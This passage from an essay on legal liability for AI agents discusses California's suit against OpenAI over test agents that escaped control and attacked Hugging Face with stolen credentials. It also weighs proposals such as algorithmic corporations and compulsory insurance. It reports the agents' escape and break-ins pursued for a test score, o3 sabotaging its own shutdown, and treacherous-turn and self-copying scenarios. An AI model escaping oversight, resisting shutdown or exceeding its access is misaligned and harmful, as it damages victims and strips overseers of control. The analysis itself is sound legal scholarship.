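The letter refers throughout to a single "OpenAI's agent", although METR later counted about 700 agents in the attack. This mistake hardly matters for the states' purposes. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, contains an error that could matter more. It says OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, when OpenAI was testing it internally. Product liability usually covers things a company has supplied to others, so it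 fits an internal test badly, whereas negligence does not depend on a sale.

Later that month Alabama opened its own investigation into possible breaches of the state's consumer-protection law, and OpenAI promised to give the authorities a technical report (Arámburo and Khanna, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). California also opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

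The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, names as defendants the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1–100", a standard placeholder for people or companies the state may identify later. No AI instance is a defendant. The state alleges unfair competition and public nuisance.

The state argues that OpenAI is at fault because the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave deceptively and destructively, removed their safeguards for testing, and ran them in an environment they could escape from. It says OpenAI then missed or ignored signs of escape in the weeks before the attack, while assuring the public that such tests were strictly controlled. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the Attorney General's office that it lost control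 of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Under this theory, the state has to prove what OpenAI knew, how it ran its tests and what it told people. It does not have to prove what PHASEONE10841 or 38148c did. AB 316 may stop OpenAI from arguing that its agents acted on their own, if the court accepts that the law covers a suit brought by the state. OpenAI could still contest foreseeability, which is central to the complaint.

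A public nuisance claim is more adventurous. The doctrine traditionally covered problems such as blocked roads and polluted rivers, and courts disagree about extending it to modern industries. California courts have been relatively willing to do so. In 2017 a state appeal court upheld nuisance liability against three companies over lead paint without requiring proof of whose paint was in which house. That precedent should help a plaintiff who can't match each intrusion to a particular agent.

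Individual acts could matter again when the court sets the penalties. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each responsible defendant, plus repayment of money people lost. The penalty per defendant would be $1.75 million if each of the 700 agents counted as one violation, or over $42 million if each of the 17,000 recorded attacker actions did. The court might instead count misleading statements to the public, which would make the number of agents irrelevant.

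OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said that OpenAI took misalignment seriously, had published detailed technical and independent reports, had strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with the Attorney General's office. The comparison with other labs could help OpenAI in court, because common practice in an industry is relevant to what counts as reasonable care. But American courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless, and if every major lab knew about the problem, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that it couldn't have foreseen it.

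The two sides also disagree about cooperation. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The independent report is the most detailed public account of the attack, but METR's agreed questions didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The report therefore contains little about the matters California has to prove, and the state will need OpenAI's internal test plans, warnings and monitoring records.

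## Proposals to make a lasting legal entity answerable

California is suing OpenAI rather than the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The agents had no money for a court to take and had presumably stopped running months before the state filed its complaint. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel and colleagues argue that the law will nevertheless have to put pressure on AIs themselves as well as on the people behind them. They propose doing this through a new kind of company, owned by humans and run by AIs, that outlasts any particular instance.

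They begin with the home network that strayed onto a defence contractor's access point, and ask how many AI actors were involved, which could be one or dozens. They also offer two explanations of what went wrong. In one, a stranger had used a GPT-7 instance to hijack home networks, and fifteen Qwen instances working for it deceived an innocent instance of Claude. In the other, nobody meant any harm, and an AI belonging to a mapping service called MeshBoost wrongly told the others that the routers were open to the public. The householder would have much the same evidence in both cases.

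### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues compare *thin identity*, the link from an AI's action to an answerable human, to the rules that require banks to identify their customers. In the home-network story, thin identity would lead investigators to the stranger or to the people who ran MeshBoost's AI, and a court could then ask whether they had been malicious or careless. Existing liability law mostly needs only this link to a human.

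*Thick identity* sorts AIs into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals, so that the law can penalize the unit that misbehaved. An AI has a goal in this sense if it behaves in complex ways that tend to bring about a certain result, whether or not it feels anything. The paper also uses this definition to answer the charge of anthropomorphism. Its scheme requires penalties to change what an AI does, and it would work just as well on an AI that feels no fear.

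The case for thick identity starts from the limits of human control. Suppose a Wal-Mart employee murdered several people and the law could punish only Wal-Mart. The company may have had no way of knowing what the employee planned, and it can't watch everyone constantly, whereas the employee could easily have chosen not to kill. Arbel and colleagues think AI agents will often be in the employee's position. An agent's goals come from a mixture of training data, rewards, instructions and circumstances that nobody fully controls, and checking its every decision would cost more than the agent saves.

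The comparison between AI developers and employers is fair up to a point. A developer can test ten thousand copies of an AI before deploying one, and can retrain every copy with the same bad habit overnight, which Wal-Mart can't do with its employees. Making the developer pay for harm should therefore prevent more of it than making an ordinary employer pay. But OpenAI had these advantages in July and still traced the attack to its own agents only after the victim had announced it.

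The next premise is that AIs respond to incentives. Agents already adjust to obstacles. If a tool is missing they look for another, and if a computer is slow they move the work elsewhere. A legal penalty is another obstacle, so a competent agent that learns of it should take it into account, even if nobody trained it to respect the law. Arbel and colleagues have put a simulation online in which readers can vary the penalties and watch language models change their choices. The simulation is decent evidence about models that have just read what the penalty is, but weaker evidence about an agent in the middle of a long job that has never come across the rule.

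Finally, an incentive works only if it reaches the actor whose goals it affects. In one thought experiment, the twins Anna and Betty share their goals. The law then has to punish both, because Anna will willingly confess to Betty's wrongs and give Betty her savings before a court can seize them. In another version, Betty doesn't care about Anna, but Anna always gets the blame. Punishing Anna then doesn't affect Betty, and the law should treat them as two people. So the right number of defendants depends on how the twins' goals are related, which nobody can see from outside.

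The twins establish the premise for deterrence but not for compensation. A victim who receives 2,300 euros doesn't much mind which twin paid.

### The algorithmic corporation

An *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, would be a legal person. This means that the law would let it own property, make contracts, and bring and defend lawsuits in its own name, as it does for ordinary companies. If the traveller had used one to book the flight, it could have worked like this:

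1. The traveller registers the A-corp, which receives a unique number. The register records its owner and its public key, and a change of owner takes effect only when the register shows it.
2. The traveller gives the A-corp some money, say 3,000 euros.
3. `81c4` becomes its manager and receives the master certificate, a private key that can commit the A-corp to anything the law allows.
4. `81c4` signs a narrower permission for `9d07`, for instance to buy one flight for at most 400 euros within the next minute.
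5. The agency checks the signature and the limit against the register. An order for 2,300 euros fails.

The proposal adds a legal rule to a delegation chain with a company at the top. An act is legally the A-corp's if, and only if, it carries a valid certificate. The A-corp can't then plead that a sub-agent went beyond its instructions, because the law doesn't recognise the sub-agent. If `81c4` had signed a permission with no price limit, the A-corp would owe the agency 2,300 euros, and neither side would need to know which instance had made the mistake.

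This would replace most arguments about apparent authority with a lookup that takes milliseconds, but unlike Google's payment protocol, it would show the seller the buyer's budget. The paper is also not quite consistent about privacy. It says that A-corps publicly tie AI actions to known humans, but also that a trading partner would not ordinarily learn who the owner was.

The A-corp would pay successful claims against it from its own assets. Arbel and colleagues favour *limited liability*, the rule that protects shareholders from a company's debts, so the owner would normally risk only what they had put in. This protection is meant to encourage people to adopt A-corps, which would be voluntary at first. Courts could still make an owner pay personally ("pierce the veil") if the owner had given the A-corp too little money, mixed its funds with their own or used it for fraud. An owner who ordered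 the wrongdoing would be liable even if the court did not pierce the veil.

### Where the coherent goals come from

None of this yet gives the A-corp its own goals, but Arbel and colleagues expect them to emerge without anyone having to examine an AI's internal workings.

An AI needs resources to pursue any goal, above all the computing power it runs on. If A-corps hold those resources, the instance with the master key has a strong reason to be careful about sharing it. Suppose one Claude instance has instructions to book its user a flight to Istanbul and another has instructions to book one to Copenhagen. If the first holds the key and shares it freely, the second may spend the money on the Copenhagen flight, and the first will have no legal remedy. A prudent keyholder would at first let the other instance only research taxis to the airport, then extend its permissions as it proved reliable.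 It could even compensate an instance with quite different goals by letting it use some of the A-corp's computing time.

Instances will sometimes misjudge one another, but selection is supposed to deal with that. An A-corp whose managers have conflicting goals will waste its money, run out of computing power and disappear, leaving those that happen to be organised around compatible goals. The paper calls A-corps "markets for personal identity".

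The mechanism is clever, and ordinary firms work a little like this. But selection removes A-corps that lose money, which aren't always the ones that cause harm. An A-corp that profits from undetected fraud will flourish. Human owners can also interfere with selection by putting money into a failing A-corp or taking a good one's profits as dividends. The paper acknowledges the dividend problem in a footnote, and replies that a sensible owner might let productive AIs keep some of the money for their own purposes. An owner would have to be patient, and perhaps wealthy, to agree to that.

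### Making registration compulsory

A-corps would need a register that any business could query. The authors think the technology for this is ordinary. Web browsers already check billions of certificates a day. Wyoming and Tennessee legally recognise organisations that members govern through software, but these organisations usually rely on blockchains, which the authors think A-corps should probably avoid.

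The A-corp proposal doesn't rely on voluntary adoption, which its authors expect to fall short. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never had the chance to check its credentials. Some agents will present false ones, some customers prefer anonymous suppliers, and others would rather not know whom they are dealing with. The proposal would therefore require AI agents taking economically significant actions to present A-corp credentials, and businesses to check them or risk sharing the liability. A lighter version would cover only areas such as finance, healthcare, driving and critical infrastructure, and might well exclude airline tickets.

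### Would the threat of loss work?

The 40-second sub-agent is the hardest case for the theory. Suppose `9d07`'s only goal is to get a seat booked. If the A-corp loses 2,300 euros next month, the loss can't obstruct a goal that `9d07` has already achieved. The agents in July similarly wanted a good test score, and a fine on a company account would have mattered to them only if it lowered that score.

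Arbel and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that some goals outlast the instance that has them. An instance might behave as if it mattered that users get help, whichever instance provides it. They cite 2025 experiments by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, resistance increased among the models that already resisted. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. The experiments concern shutdown rather than money, so they only indirectly support the idea that an instance would protect an A-corp's bank balance beyond its own end.

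The A-corp proposal also includes training AIs inside A-corps, so that rewards and penalties fall on the whole entity. That might work, but the developer's training would then achieve much of what the law was supposed to achieve. For now, the theory seems plausible for a manager that runs for months, but a brief sub-agent is controlled mainly by the narrow permission its manager signed.

Even a rational manager will ignore losses that the A-corp can't pay. Suppose the A-corp can save 200 euros by skipping a safety check, but doing so creates a 1 per cent chance of causing 50,000 euros of damage to a stranger. The expected damage is 500 euros, so the check is worth making. But if the A-corp owns only 1,000 euros, its own expected loss is 1 per cent of that, or 10 euros, and the manager skips the check. The A-corp would need more than 20,000 euros in assets for its expected loss to exceed the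 saving. The paper relies on veil piercing and wary trading partners to discourage underfunded A-corps. The stranger, unlike a trading partner, can't refuse to deal with one, and veil piercing requires a second legal argument after the damage is done.

More seriously, the certificate rule doesn't suit break-ins, because intruders don't show their own certificates. It suits contracts, where the other side can insist on seeing one. The agents in the home-network story got onto other people's access points with default passwords, and the ones in July used stolen credentials. If an act without the certificate isn't the A-corp's act, a manager could protect the A-corp's money by doing anything illegal without the certificate. A court could prevent this by holding the A-corp responsible for whatever its computing power was used for, but the victim would then have to trace the act to that computing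 power, which the certificate was supposed to make unnecessary.

The paper's best reply is that an AI outside the system would struggle to buy computing power, since sellers would prefer customers they can sue. This would hamper an escaped copy of a model, but not the July agents, which were running on OpenAI's computers.

### Two larger fears

Some AI safety researchers worry about a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough not to have to. Giving such an AI a company could help it reach that point sooner. Arbel and colleagues reply that a misaligned AI would seek resources anyway, and that A-corps would draw it towards resources that the state can see and confiscate. An AI with a lawful way to pursue its goals also has less to gain from rebellion, and other A-corps that profit from a stable order would have reason to stop one that threatened that order.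 They don't claim that this solves alignment. Confiscation happens only after the AI has misbehaved, and it helps only if the AI has left its assets where a court can find them.

The other fear is that successful A-corps would end up owning much of the economy. The proposal's defence is that this outcome has to be compared with the alternative. If AI replaces a lot of human labour, the profits have to go somewhere, and at present they may well go to a few AI companies. The state could tax A-corps and use the money to support people who lose their jobs. Voters could also ban A-corps from critical sectors, or let them grow only as they earned a record of trustworthiness.

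This depends on voters keeping control of politics. The US Supreme Court held in *Citizens United* (2010) that corporations have a constitutional right to spend money to influence elections. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) builds on that ruling to warn that if companies run by software are already rich when a legislature tries to regulate them, they can pay to oppose the regulation, possibly anonymously.

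### Companies with nobody in charge

Creating a software-run company may not require a new law. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) describes how to make one from a limited liability company (LLC), a common American business form whose owners are called members. A founder sets up an LLC, adopts an operating agreement under which a program determines the company's actions, transfers the program and its computer to the company, and resigns. The company then has no members and continues to follow the program. If a state requires an LLC to have a member, the founder can set up two, make each the sole member of the other, and resign from both.

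The program needn't be intelligent. It could run a simple escrow service and keep a lawyer on retainer to avoid losing lawsuits by default. The lawyer Matt Scherer objects that courts would not let an LLC continue once its only member had left. Bayern answers that company law has accepted stranger arrangements, including the one-person company, which once looked like a loophole. Only one state would need to allow this, because other states normally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it was formed.

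LoPucki doubts that a company can have no members but accepts that the circular pair probably works. He also tested the corporate form in Delaware by registering BA 230 Corporation with a certificate that replaced its board of directors with an LLC, and the state granted the charter.

Bayern and LoPucki disagree about the danger. Bayern had argued that such a company could do little that software couldn't already do with one willing human collaborator. LoPucki replies that the collaborator is a safeguard, because virtually any human would refuse to commit some crimes, and the state can imprison one who doesn't refuse. Without the human, a program can be entirely ruthless, and it can copy itself faster than anyone can recruit another accomplice. In one of LoPucki's examples, ten jurisdictions are each 90 per cent likely to ban such companies, and a program sets up a copy in each. On average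 one copy survives, and if the ten decisions are independent, the chance that at least one survives is about 65 per cent.

An A-corp would have an identifiable human owner, unlike the companies LoPucki had in mind, but his evidence on company registration still raises a problem for the proposal. He describes an experiment in which the political scientist J.C. Sharman asked 54 firms in 22 countries to set up a company without certified proof of his identity, and 17 were willing. A register of A-corp owners would be reliable only if someone checked the owners' identities, and governments earn money from registering companies, which may discourage strict checks. In 2005 company fees supplied more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report their real owners, but the US Treasury has since exempted companies formed in the United States.

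LoPucki thought preventing or controlling companies run by algorithms would take four changes: direct regulation of advanced AI, a ban on such companies, disclosure of every company's real owners, and real-time international tracing of money. He considered these changes unlikely to come in time. Arbel and colleagues think governments can instead control access to things an AI can't do without, such as American markets and computing power. That looks more achievable than amending thousands of company laws, though it would work only on AIs that trade openly.

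LoPucki and Arbel and colleagues disagree less about deterrence than they seem to. LoPucki says that nobody can deter an algorithmic entity from pursuing its goals, as distinct from using particular means to achieve them. Arbel and colleagues mostly want to deter the means. Their approach could stop a flight-booking A-corp from breaking into an airline's database, but it could not stop an AI whose goal is to break in.

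### Leaving responsibility with humans and firms

Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, reject the premise that law should manage software through incentives and penalties. Because an AI agent is software, its makers can build limits into it. It usually reaches the outside world through services that require an account and often a payment method, which restricts what it can do and ties it to a user. Desai and Riedl would also extend training to cover loyalty, so that an agent wouldn't pay $350 for a record player that costs $300 elsewhere just because the more expensive shop gives the agent's maker a commission. Fining the agent would be pointless, since the fault lies in the company's deal and in how it built the product.

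They also fear that the more the law treats software as an independent actor, the more companies will try to limit their liability for what it does. They see Air Canada's argument about its chatbot as an early and predictable attempt. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on legal personality, likewise observes that company law already struggles with the temptations limited liability creates, and that AI can take part in commerce without any new form of personhood. Blycha and colleagues add that an AI has no body or feelings through which punishment could influence it. Arbel and colleagues would answer that a corporation has neither, and that courts regularly fine corporations.

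Desai and Riedl seem right about the traveller's case. The deployer has a bank account, and putting an A-corp with 3,000 euros between it and the traveller could only make the claim harder to pursue. They are less convincing on how far account checks restrain agents, since in July the agents found credentials and used them.

Their approach also needs a firm or a user to sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. Maritime courts faced a similar problem because shipowners were often abroad or hidden behind other companies. They let claimants sue the ship itself, and could seize and sell it to pay the judgment. A court could likewise seize an ownerless agent's funds or order its software to stop. For this, the agent would need a fixed legal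 address and some duties, but not all the rights that people have. Leibo and colleagues expect ownerless agents to be common, although their examples are hypothetical. They also concede that a sanctioned agent could copy itself and start again under new credentials, as dishonest directors do when they close an indebted company and open another.

### Compulsory insurance

The same paper draws on Roman law, under which an owner could give a slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, to trade with, and the owner's liability was limited to the value of that fund. Leibo and colleagues suggest a digital version, in which AI agents must have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage they might do. The European Parliament suggested compulsory insurance for robots in 2017, in the resolution that also raised the possibility of "electronic persons".

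Insurance doesn't require making an AI system a legal person. Most countries require drivers to have insurance without treating cars as legal persons, and an injured pedestrian needs only the number plate to find the insurer. Similarly, a deployer could put a policy number in its agents' tokens so that a victim could claim without finding out which instance had acted.

Insurance also deals with the underfunded A-corp. If skipping the safety check creates an expected loss of 500 euros, an insurer that knows about it will charge at least 500 euros more, so a deployer that skips the check to save 200 euros loses money overall. This works only if the insurer knows which deployers skip the check. If it charges them all the same premium, careless ones have little reason to improve. Insurers would therefore probably require test results and logs as a condition of cover, which could give deployers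 a better reason to keep records than present law does.

Insurance for AI agents would be hard to price at first, because insurers have little claims history. A flaw in a popular model could also produce thousands of claims within hours, whereas car accidents are mostly independent of one another. Liability policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, so insurers and lawmakers would have to decide whether a break-in that an agent planned, and no human intended, counts as deliberate.

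If an agent is uninsured or can't be traced, the victim has no policy to claim on. Many countries have a fund, paid for by drivers' premiums, that compensates victims of hit-and-run accidents. A similar fund for AI agents could compensate someone in Hugging Face's position even if nobody identified the agent or whoever ran it. But careful deployers would be paying for careless ones, and whoever ran the agent would pay nothing.
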